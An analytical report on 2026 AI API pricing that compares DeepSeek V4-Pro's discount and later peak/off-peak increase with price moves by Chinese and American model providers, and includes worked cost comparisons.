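The price changes at four other companies had much less in common than news coverage suggested. By mid-June, news reports were describing them as part of the same wave, and Jiang wrote that Xiaomi's cut had prompted other leading developers to follow.

| Company | Model | Price change | Kind of model | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 50% off from May 26 | Flagship | Sales promotion |
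| MiniMax | M3 | 50% off at launch in June | Flagship | Temporary at first, later permanent |
| Tencent | Hy-MT2-Pro | Input down 67%, output down 56% from June 12 | Translation | No end date reported |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 Mini | New model at half the price of the standard version, mid-June | Video | Regular price |

On May 26, Alibaba offered half-price access and some free daily use of Qwen3.7-Max, its newest and strongest model. Xiaomi's new prices took effect the next day, so they did not trigger the offer. DeepSeek's announcement four days before the offer could have prompted it. But Jiang links the offer to 618, a shopping festival that Chinese retailers hold around June 18 every year, and the festival is enough to explain the sale.

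Despite the lower price, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that prices for models and other cloud services would keep rising for one to two years and that the cost of servers had more than doubled since January 2025, The Business Times reported.

MiniMax has a stronger case for inclusion, because M3 was its flagship and the lower price lasted. MiniMax released M3 on June 1 at a list price twice that of its predecessor, M2.7, according to 龙, in *中国模型正“走出”价格战，“走向”智能战*. It sold M3 at half price from the start, and APIYI (2026), a reseller, listed the offer as ending on June 8. MiniMax then made the half price permanent. *MiniMax API*, a price listing, gives M3's rates as 2.1 yuan for input and 8.4 for output, the same as M2.7's.

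MiniMax had therefore cancelled a price increase, as DeepSeek had done in May. Customers who moved from M2.7 to M3 paid no less than before. The discount also lasted longer than DeepSeek's low price. In November, Puter's *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026) still listed M3 at 50% off.

MiniMax had its own reasons to keep the price down. Developers complained about M3's price and its relatively weak programming, 龙 reports, and the company's shares fell by as much as 77% from their June 1 high. Part of that fall came in July, when early investors became free to sell. DeepSeek's cheaper alternative for developers was probably another reason to keep the price down. In August, JPMorgan analysts thought an increase in DeepSeek's prices would ease the pressure on MiniMax, according to Wallstreetcn's *JPMorgan* (2026).

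But MiniMax did not match DeepSeek's rates. It charged 0.42 yuan for cached input, about 17 times DeepSeek's price. The day of programming work would have cost 7.56 yuan on M3, compared with 4.425 on V4-Pro, even without MiniMax's separate charge for writing to the cache. MiniMax also kept a 100% surcharge on M3 requests above 512,000 tokens.

Tencent cut the price of a minor product, the translation model Hy-MT2-Pro. *混元 API*, a listing of Tencent's models, gives the new price as 0.5 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. The percentages in 智通财经's *Tencent Cloud* (2026) imply an old price of 1.5 and 4.5 yuan. That was already below V4-Pro's May rates, so V4-Pro had not been undercutting it. V4-Flash had been cheaper than Hy-MT2-Pro since April, but DeepSeek did not change V4-Flash's price in May. The cut brought Hy-MT2-Pro to the same price as Hy-MT2-Plus, the next model down in the family,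 so Tencent may simply have been aligning prices within its own range.

Tencent's flagship language model at the time was a preview of Hy3. The listing shows a price of 1.2 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output in short requests, with cached input at 0.4 yuan. None of the reports on the June cuts mentions a reduction for this model. In March, Tencent Cloud had raised the prices of its core models by more than 430%, according to The Business Times.

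In early June, Tencent did follow DeepSeek in one respect by cutting its prices for the V4 models it hosts. On June 15, it halved its price for MiniMax's M3. Both cuts passed on the developers' lower prices, but reports sometimes counted them as separate moves in a price war. Global Times, for example, listed Tencent's M3 cut among the latest examples of falling prices, while Jiang listed MiniMax's own cut for the same model. Another Tencent service, CloudBase, lowered its M3 price only on July 6, according to its *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* (2026).

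ByteDance released a new, cheaper version of its video generator, Seedance 2.0 Mini, rather than cutting the price of an existing model. It launched on June 15 according to Jiang, or June 16 according to Global Times. Turning an image into a video cost 23 yuan per million tokens, and turning one video into another cost 14 yuan. V4-Pro does not generate video, so customers could not use it instead. On June 23 ByteDance released Doubao 2.1, a new version of its main language model, at twice the price of the previous version.

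Of these companies, only Xiaomi made a lasting cut to the price of an existing flagship, and only Xiaomi copied DeepSeek's rates. MiniMax may have kept M3's price down partly because of DeepSeek. The only evidence connecting Alibaba's promotion to DeepSeek's cut is its timing, and there is no evidence of a connection for the translation and video models.

### Whether there was a price war

In 2026 Xiaomi matched DeepSeek's price but did not go below it, and DeepSeek did not respond with another cut. In the price war of May 2024, by contrast, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent kept cutting prices in response to one another.

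Analysts who saw a price war in June pointed to intense competition. Jiang reported that Bank of America Securities found only small differences in ability between the leading Chinese models, which makes it easier for customers to choose by price. But competition can be intense while most companies keep their prices up.

In Morgan Stanley's survey of eight Chinese companies, the average price of output was 80% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025. Global Times summarized this by writing that prices "rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026", but the survey does not show that prices rose 80%, or at all, between April and June. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea of a price war that spring.

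The survey is also a poor measure of how prices changed after DeepSeek's announcement, because a quarterly average combines April, before the announcement, with June. Xiaomi, which made the largest cut, was not among the eight companies, and a cut by one of them may barely change the average. If each company counts equally, the fall in V4-Pro's output price from 24 yuan to 6 lowers the average by only 2.25 yuan.

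A company can also raise the average by releasing a more expensive model, without changing existing prices. DeepSeek did this with V4-Pro. Even at the May price, its output cost twice as much as V3.2-Exp's had the previous autumn.

A second survey, by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, uses a more recent starting point. After adjusting for different billing methods, it found that the average Chinese price rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). Average daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times the December level. The price increase is strong evidence against an industry-wide decline in 2026, but these averages too could hide a short dip in May and June.

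China's two largest sellers of online access to models, ByteDance and Alibaba, did not follow DeepSeek with lasting cuts to their main models. ByteDance doubled the price of its main model a month after DeepSeek's announcement. Alibaba held a sale but told investors to expect higher prices. In 2025, ByteDance's cloud business had more than 40% of the market, measured in tokens, and Alibaba Cloud had about 30%, according to IDC figures in The Business Times.

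The shortage of computing power probably explains much of this. Low prices attract requests that a company with no spare chips cannot serve. IDC's Cui Tingting attributed the cloud companies' price increases to short supply and longer delivery times for hardware. In 2024 those companies had used cheap models to bring in cloud customers. By 2026 they had more demand than they could easily meet, so they gained less from selling capacity at low prices.

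There is also little sign that Chinese companies in general were selling below cost. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone. That is hard to reconcile with the costs DeepSeek disclosed in 2025, by which the May price was about three times the cost of renting the chips. UBS Securities estimated in July that Chinese developers had gross margins of 20% to 40% on API sales, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*. Those margins are lower than their foreign rivals reported, but they leave room for a profit before the cost of training new models. Xiaomi was taking a greater risk than most, because by Luo's account it needed nearly full servers to break even.

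## American prices in May 2026 and the cuts of that summer

American companies were raising their prices when DeepSeek made V4-Pro's discount permanent. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April at twice the price of GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5*. On May 19, three days before DeepSeek's announcement, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Anthropic charged the same rates for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but the new model splits the same text into more tokens, so customers' bills rose. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, thought all three companies were testing what prices their API customers would accept.

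### The price lists compared

The table gives the companies' own rates for May 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The last two columns apply them to the day of programming work described earlier, with 9 million cached input tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

| | Cached input | New input | Output | Day's work | Multiple of V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 | $0.64 | 1 |
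| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.15 | 1.50 | 9 | $4.65 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 5 | 25 | $14.50 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 30 | $15.50 | 24 |

The American rates come from Google's price page, OpenAI's *API Pricing*, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on May 12. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were flagships, like V4-Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash belonged to Google's faster, cheaper line, though its $9 output price was still three-quarters of the $12 charged for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

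All three American companies also have charges that the table leaves out and that DeepSeek does not have. Anthropic raises its price for new text from $5 to $6.25 if the customer caches it for five minutes, and to $10 for an hour. A customer who caches all the new input for five minutes pays $15.75 for the day's work, slightly more than on GPT-5.5. Google charges $1 an hour for every million tokens it stores, so storing 100,000 tokens for eight hours adds 80 cents. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*.

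All three American companies charge half price for batches of requests that can wait. That discount is of little use to an agent, which needs each answer before it can send the next request.

Cached input accounts for much of the gap. V4-Pro's price was about 1/12 of GPT-5.5's for new input and 1/138 for cached input. With no cache hits, the day's work would cost $4.52 on V4-Pro and $56 on GPT-5.5, a ratio of 12 instead of 24. The price ratio was therefore about twice as large for an agent that keeps resending its history as for a program that sends new text each time.

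V4-Pro would have been much cheaper than the American flagship models even if DeepSeek had let the discount lapse. The day's work would have cost $2.57 at the list price, a sixth of what it cost on GPT-5.5.

Some press comparisons were badly wrong. The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, yet said V4-Pro was cheaper than all its American rivals. At those rates, Gemini would have been cheaper. Google actually charged $1.50 for input and $9 for output, and $0.15 was its rate for cached input. The article also compared V4-Pro with GPT-5, at $2.50 and $10, although OpenAI's flagship by then was GPT-5.5, at $5 and $30. It described Google as repeatedly cutting Gemini's prices, days after Google had tripled the price of its Flash line.

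### Why the price of a token misleads

A million tokens can hold different amounts of text on different models. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and one tokenizer may need three tokens for a word that another covers with two. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer for Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same input can become up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the kind of text.

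Some customers saw larger increases. The developer Abhishek Ray measured an average of 1.325 times as many tokens with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6 on real material from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 1.47 times as many on technical documentation, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*. If the token counts in the day's work came from Opus 4.6, the bill on Opus 4.7 could reach $19.58, a 35% increase, although list prices did not change.

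DeepSeek's tokenizer probably reduces V4-Pro's price advantage a little. By the companies' rules of thumb, V4-Pro would need about 20% more tokens than GPT-5.5 for the same English text, which would reduce its advantage on the day's work from 24 times to 20. These rules are rough, and the ratio would differ for code or Chinese.

Reasoning can make a larger difference, because customers pay for it as output and the amount varies greatly between models and between settings of the same model. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7 produces more reasoning than Opus 4.6 at higher effort settings, although in its own coding test the new model used fewer tokens overall to reach a given score.

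### The cost of a whole test suite

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, avoids both problems by totaling the cost of running a model through its entire Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. The total reflects how the model splits text and how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) put the cost of testing V4-Pro at $1,071 at launch prices. Chow's *DeepSeek V4 Pro tops global bang-for-buck ranking after 75% price cut* reported that it was $268 after the permanent cut, and that GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much and Opus 4.7 about 19 times as much. Since $268 is a quarter of $1,071, the firm seems to have applied the new prices to its April run rather than repeated the run.

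The multiples of 12 and 19 apply to the American models at their highest effort settings. Willison listed the firm's figures for other settings a few days before the announcement.

| Model and setting | Cost of the test suite | Multiple of V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, May price | $268 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | $1,199 | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.7, no reasoning | $1,217 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort | $1,552 | 5.8 |
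| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | $3,357 | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | $5,117 | 19.1 |

GPT-5.5's output price was 34 times V4-Pro's, but GPT-5.5 cost only about 12 times as much to test because V4-Pro used more tokens. V4-Pro generated 190 million output tokens during the tests, which Artificial Analysis ranked among the highest totals it had seen. GPT-5.5 cannot have generated more than 112 million, since at $30 per million those tokens alone would have accounted for the full $3,357 cost of testing it.

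DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, cost $71 on the same measure, so V4-Pro was nearly four times as expensive even at the May price. The two models cost about the same for the day's work, which is mostly cached input, but customers who moved up to V4-Pro paid considerably more for hard problems with little repeated text.

These totals do not measure whether the answers were right. V4-Pro scored 52 on the index, ten points above V3.2 and two below Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time. It led the open-weight models on a separate set of office-style tasks. But it had a serious weakness in factual questions. When it did not know the answer, it responded anyway 94% of the time.

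V4-Pro did not clearly offer the most intelligence per dollar, despite the headline on Chow's report. The article itself only places it among the best. V4-Flash scored 47 and cost $113 to test at launch, which gave it far more points per dollar than V4-Pro, which scored five points higher but cost $155 more to test.

How much a buyer saves depends on what the model's mistakes cost. On the day's work, V4-Pro saved $14.86 compared with GPT-5.5, which pays for about 15 minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If V4-Pro's mistakes took up more than an extra 15 minutes a day, GPT-5.5 was cheaper overall. V4-Pro is the better value where software can check the result, as with code that has good tests, because a customer could run it 24 times for the price of one GPT-5.5 run and keep whichever attempt passed.

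By August, Artificial Analysis was also publishing an average cost per task, which was $0.03 for V4-Flash, compared with $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.86 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* presented these figures as the cost of the full test suite, which cannot be right, because running the suite on V4-Flash had cost $113 in April.

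### What kept buyers from switching

Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026, according to The Next Web. Assuming it used Opus 4.7 with the same mix of tokens as in the day's work, that volume would have cost about $13 million on V4-Pro. Companies with bills that large had reasons other than price to stay with their providers.

Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told InfoWorld that V4-Pro's capabilities had largely caught up with those of Western models in some areas, Techzine reported, which implies that it still lagged in others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). He is a competitor and was talking about a narrow set of skills, so his estimate is weak evidence about ordinary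 office work.

Buyers could also use different models for different tasks. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal report from June, described tools that send routine steps to cheap models and save Claude or ChatGPT for the hard ones. Executives who used them reported savings of up to 95% on some work. Dan Robinson, founder of the bug-finding startup Detail, had moved 90% of the company's work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and Zhipu's GLM.

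Shah thought DeepSeek still lagged in customer support, integration with other software and presence on the big cloud platforms. DeepSeek had no customer service staff for its API, according to the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's talk. It also allowed only 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro, which could be an obstacle for a company with thousands of employees. There was also a risk that DeepSeek would withdraw its low prices, as it had before, but this risk was modest because customers could switch to DeepSeek and back by changing a few settings.

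Data was a harder obstacle to overcome, because a company that uses DeepSeek's API sends its source code, contracts or customer records to a provider in China. Liu (2026) noted in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that some US government bodies bar DeepSeek from their devices. The location of the servers may hardly matter to a company that writes advertising copy, but it can rule out the service for a bank or a defense contractor at any price.

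### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek of "distillation attacks", meaning improperly training its models on Claude's answers. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's responses to many prompts and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies commonly distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission, and the dispute is about permission. The Next Web reported in May that DeepSeek had not addressed the accusation in any detail and that the matter was unresolved.

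The Next Web argued that, if the accusation is true, V4-Pro's low price reflects Anthropic's research spending rather than DeepSeek's engineering. This is only partly convincing, because distillation can make a model cheaper to train but not cheaper to run. V4-Pro's low running costs come from its published design. Distillation could, however, have given DeepSeek a better model for the same training budget, so that it had less spending to recover from customers.

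The accusation raised a different worry for buyers, that a company building a product on V4-Pro might later have to explain to its customers or lawyers where the model's abilities came from, even if it hosted the model elsewhere.

### The price of keeping data out of China

Customers who object to sending their text to DeepSeek can run V4-Pro on their own machines or use a host outside China, because its weights are open and its MIT license allows commercial use.

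Customers who chose this route gave up much of the discount. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the August version of V4-Pro at $1.32 for new input, $0.13 for cached input and $3.96 for output. The day's work costs $3.28 at those rates, five times as much as at DeepSeek's May price but about a fifth of the GPT-5.5 bill. Customers who could wait up to 24 hours for results would pay $1.69.

Keeping data out of China weakened the case for V4-Pro, but buyers still saved money. At Doubleword's price, they saved $12.22 over GPT-5.5 on the day's work instead of $14.86.

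Running the model in-house suits only heavy users. Amit Jaju of the consultancy Ankura argued that companies would benefit most on their own infrastructure, and Techzine added that outside hosts' charges can reduce the savings. But V4-Pro's experts take up nearly 800 gigabytes, so a company would need at least one server with eight large chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for older chips in 2025, such a server costs $384 a day whether or not anyone uses it. A company would need about 25 times the day's work before its own server became cheaper than GPT-5.5, and 600 times before it became cheaper than DeepSeek's API.

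### From rising prices to falling ones

Despite these obstacles, DeepSeek gained American users quickly. Its share of AI use on Vercel, which hosts web software, rose from 1% in April to 17% in May, the Journal reported. From mid-May, DeepSeek was the most-used AI company on OpenRouter. Most of that growth came before May 22, so the temporary discount was enough to attract these customers.

DeepSeek's 17% share of Vercel's tokens made up a much smaller share of spending. If the other 83% had cost as much as GPT-5.5's tokens, DeepSeek would have accounted for less than 1% of the spending.

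Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on June 11 that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too. According to the Journal, OpenAI thought it would do well in a price war because it had secured computing power earlier, at far lower prices than those of mid-2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at a company event that costs had suddenly become "a huge issue" for customers.

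In early July OpenAI launched its next models, the flagship Sol, the mid-sized Terra and the smallest, Luna, without starting a price war. On July 15 Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war as rivalry with Anthropic, China*, reported that Altman was considering a 75% price cut for flagship software to counter Claude's gains and cheap Chinese models.

On July 30, three weeks after launching the models, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left the price of Sol, the flagship, unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Luna's cut was larger than DeepSeek's 75%. Sol's output still cost $30 per million tokens, the same as GPT-5.5's in May.

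The table shows what changed that summer, with input and output prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Earlier or planned price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Gemini 3.6 Flash (replacing 3.5 Flash) | 1.50 and 9 | 1.50 and 7.50 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (replacing Opus 4.8) | 5 and 25 | 5 and 25 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 and 6 | 0.20 and 1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 and 15 | 2 and 12 |
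| August | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 and 15, from September | 2 and 10 |

If OpenAI bills Luna's cached input at a tenth of the ordinary rate, as it did for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, Luna's price cut reduced the cost of the day's work from $3.10 to $0.62. That is two cents less than the same work cost on V4-Pro, whose May price was still in force. But Luna was a small model, and its closer rival was V4-Flash, on which the work cost $0.22.

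Luna's output cost more than four times as much as V4-Flash's, but at its highest effort setting Luna performed about as well as V4-Flash and cost a little under twice as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis tests cited in Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

Neither of Anthropic's two moves was an ordinary price cut. It advertised Opus 5 as offering frontier intelligence at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model, which cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Opus 5 did cost half as much, but so had Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Customers who upgraded from Opus 4.8 therefore got a better model at the same rates.

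Anthropic had set an introductory price of $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, until August 31, and a standard price of $3 and $15 after that. In mid-August it canceled the increase, which would have raised the cost of the day's work from $5.80 to $8.70. Like DeepSeek's announcement in May, the decision left the price customers were already paying unchanged.

Google also made a modest cut, lowering the output price of its main Flash model by 17%, and the model's average cost per task fell from $0.59 to $0.50, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. But the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released alongside it, cost $2.50 for output, up from $1.50 for the previous Flash-Lite.

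The Financial Times reported on August 14 that the prices customers paid to the leading American companies had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July, according to an index from the data firm Silicon Data. *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'*, 최's Korean summary of the report, quotes Mantas Lukauskas of the web host Hostinger, who said the companies were defending their mid-range models while holding the price of their best ones.

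### How far DeepSeek was the cause

The Financial Times attributed the cuts to competition from China. Rising bills were pushing companies toward cheaper models, helping developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek win users from Silicon Valley to Europe, according to its report, which Ars Technica carried as *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). DoorDash and Airbnb were among the companies that had capped their AI spending or adopted Chinese models.

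OpenAI instead credited its cuts to efficiency, and in particular to Sol, which had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models and lowered serving costs by 20%, according to Contrary Research's *The Frontier AI Price Wars Continue*. That saving matches Terra's 20% price cut but is far too small to explain Luna's. If Luna's price fell by 80% and its costs by 20%, OpenAI's revenue per dollar of serving cost fell by three quarters. Unless Luna benefited from much larger savings that OpenAI did not describe, the company chose to earn less per token.

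Altman more or less confirmed this on a podcast, saying that OpenAI would have so much usage that it did not need to be a "gigantically high-margin business", as Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported. He was betting that demand would grow a lot at lower prices, the opposite of what Liang told DeepSeek's investors in May.

Competition therefore explains most of Luna's cut, but DeepSeek was not the only competitor. In June OpenAI was watching Anthropic, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both had also moved business customers from flat fees to charges based on use, which made the cost of each token far more visible to those customers. That would have put pressure on prices even without any Chinese models.

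The dates also make it less likely that V4-Pro's permanent price triggered the summer's cuts. Xiaomi matched it within four days, but OpenAI waited almost ten weeks. In between, OpenAI launched Luna at $1 and $6, when DeepSeek's prices were already public. If the May announcement had worried OpenAI much, it could have launched Luna at a lower price. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind during July, and the most likely Chinese cause is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in the middle of that month. Axios described Kimi K3 as the model bearing down on the American market when the price war began.

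Kimi K3 was expensive by DeepSeek's standards, at $15 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. It competed with the American flagships on quality at about half their price, but Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at medium effort matched it on results and cost per task. V4-Flash put more pressure on the cheapest American models, but DeepSeek had not changed V4-Flash's price in May, and the improved version came out on July 31, a day after OpenAI's cuts.

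DeepSeek probably contributed by showing in May that large numbers of American developers would use a Chinese model if it was cheap enough. That made it harder for OpenAI to keep charging $6 for the output of a small model. There is little sign that DeepSeek affected the price of any American flagship. Sonnet 5's price owes at least as much to competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just cut Terra's input price to the same $2.

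American prices kept falling after DeepSeek raised its own on August 17. Google priced Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of the year, half the rates of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic charged $0.25 for cached input on Fable 5.1, down from $1 on Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic advertises Opus 5.5 as 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5.

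## How the permanent price ended, June to December 2026

On June 29, 2026, four weeks after the May price became V4-Pro's regular price, DeepSeek told its API customers by email that it would soon charge double during busy hours. It never introduced that surcharge. In August it replaced the May price with rates that were higher at all hours and highest during the Chinese working day.

### The surcharge announced in June

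DeepSeek defined the busy hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, every day. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that the company wanted to distribute its resources better and make the service more stable. During those hours, V4-Pro would cost 0.05 yuan for a cache hit, 6 yuan for a miss and 12 yuan for output, twice the May price, which would still apply at other times. The day of programming work described earlier would have cost 8.85 yuan at peak and 4.425 yuan otherwise.

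Some developers complained that the surcharge covered most of the Chinese working day but would largely spare customers in Europe and America, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek即将实行峰谷定价引热议* (2026). A long-time user of the API thought DeepSeek would still be cheap at double the price, and cared more about how much the finished V4 would improve. Others expected Chinese rivals to copy the plan, so that token prices would vary by time of day, like electricity tariffs.

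DeepSeek had tied the surcharge to the official release of V4, planned for mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). The finished V4-Flash came out on July 31 and the finished V4-Pro on August 13, nearly a month late by Caixin's count.

Some reports nevertheless described the surcharge as already in force. China Daily's *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services*, published on August 6, said DeepSeek was charging double on weekdays. But Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, had checked the official price page the evening before. DeepSeek wrote there that it would "soon adopt" peak pricing on all days, not only weekdays, but had not yet announced a start date. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) also describes V4-Pro's earlier prices as flat rates. Customers therefore almost certainly paid the May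 price at all hours until August 17.

### The new rates of August

On August 6, DeepSeek warned customers to expect a "relatively large increase" in its API prices and to plan their use accordingly, but it gave no figures. It published the new rates a week later, on the day it released the finished V4-Pro. They took effect three days after that, at 16:00 UTC on August 16 (midnight in Beijing, at the start of August 17).

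In the text of its English announcement, DeepSeek (2026) called the change a pricing "update" and said that off-peak rates were 50% lower than peak rates. Every off-peak rate was higher than the price it replaced.

The May price ended a little over 12 weeks after DeepSeek announced it would be permanent, and 16 weeks after it began as a promotion. TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) gives V4-Pro's new rates in yuan per million tokens. The table compares them with the May price and the list price, and the last row applies these prices to the day of programming work.

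| | List price | May price | Off-peak, from August 17 | Peak, from August 17 | Peak ÷ May price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 12 |
| Cache miss | 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Day's work | 17.7 | 4.425 | 8.55 | 17.1 | 3.9 |

In dollars, the peak rates were $0.044, $1.32 and $3.96. V4-Flash's prices also rose, to exactly a third of V4-Pro's in yuan. The cost of the day's work on V4-Flash rose from 1.58 yuan to 5.70 at peak and 2.85 off-peak.

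Headlines gave very different figures for the same price increase. Caixin Global's "as much as 1,100%" is correct for cached input at peak, which went from 0.025 yuan to 0.30. Engadget and Bloomberg wrote of a fourfold increase, which fits the change in the output price at peak. The smallest increase was 50%, for new input off-peak.

### What the increase did to a bill

At peak, the day's work cost 9 × 0.3 + 1 × 9 + 0.2 × 27 = 2.7 + 9 + 5.4 = 17.1 yuan, 3% less than the 17.7 yuan it would have cost at April's undiscounted list price. Off-peak, the customer paid about half the list-price bill and almost twice the May bill.

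Customers with long agent sessions fared worse, because the price of cached input rose the most. The coding task from the first section, run for fifty steps instead of ten, cost 0.51 yuan at the May price and 2.52 yuan at the new peak rates. It would have cost 2.06 yuan at the list price, so such a customer paid over a fifth more at peak in August than if DeepSeek had let the discount lapse in May. Cached input made up 16% of the May bill for this task and 40% of the peak bill.

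Costs rose less for customers who sent mostly new text. One million new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost 4.2 yuan at the May price and 14.4 at peak, compared with 16.8 at the list price.

A company's costs also depended on its location. A programmer in Beijing who worked from 9 to 6 was at work through all seven peak hours. In New York in summer, those hours ran from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., so offices there paid the off-peak rate during normal working hours. A company in Copenhagen paid the peak rate all morning and the off-peak rate after lunch. DeepSeek's 2025 night discount had also favored American customers, but it did so by lowering night prices, while the 2026 scheme raised prices at all hours and raised them less at night.

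### Why DeepSeek raised the price

DeepSeek's stated reason was "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Charging double at peak serves that aim because DeepSeek has to own or rent enough chips for its busiest hour. If a customer moves a batch of work from the morning to the evening, DeepSeek can use the same chips to serve someone else in the morning.

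Spreading the load does not explain why prices also rose at night, because the June plan, with the same hours and the same two-to-one ratio, would have spread it just as well. In August, the day's work cost 8.55 yuan in the off-peak hours, almost as much as the 8.85 yuan DeepSeek had planned in June to charge in the peak hours. DeepSeek seems to have decided during those six weeks that V4 was too cheap at all hours.

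Fast-growing use is the most likely reason. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that OpenRouter customers used 0.31 trillion DeepSeek tokens in the week of January 5 and 10.5 trillion in the week of July 27. The following week they used 17.3 trillion, an increase of 65%. That week began three days after DeepSeek released the finished V4-Flash, and the company issued its price warning that Thursday.

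These figures cover all of DeepSeek's models on one platform, so they do not show how much the May price added to V4-Pro's use. Most of the growth on OpenRouter may have come from V4-Flash, whose price DeepSeek did not change in May. But the two models presumably competed for the same chips, so a surge in demand for one would have left less capacity for the other.

Other signs suggest that DeepSeek was short of capacity. The reseller APIYI could not get enough capacity from DeepSeek's own API and filled the gap through BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which charged more than DeepSeek, according to APIYI's *DeepSeek Moves to Peak/Off-Peak Billing* (2026). In early September, DeepSeek limited customers to 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro, the same as in June. The Huawei supernodes that it had expected to bring the price down were still scarce.

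The shortage of computing power also continued after the price increase. On November 16, DeepSeek capped conversation length and daily use on its free service to keep computing power for paying API customers, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Some users saw a message about insufficient computing power. Later that month, DeepSeek's Android app began showing what each exchange would have cost at API rates, which UDN reported as a step toward charging for the app.

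Higher serving costs are a poor explanation. Sacra puts the gross margin on DeepSeek's API at 82.9% for January to July, so the company took in nearly six dollars for every dollar it spent on providing the service. The figure combines several models, and most of those months came before the May price became the regular one, but a margin that high leaves a lot of room for costs to rise. UDN's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*, citing internal figures from The Information, puts DeepSeek's overall gross margin for the same months at 44.6%. The free app probably accounts for much of the difference, because it uses chips and earns nothing.

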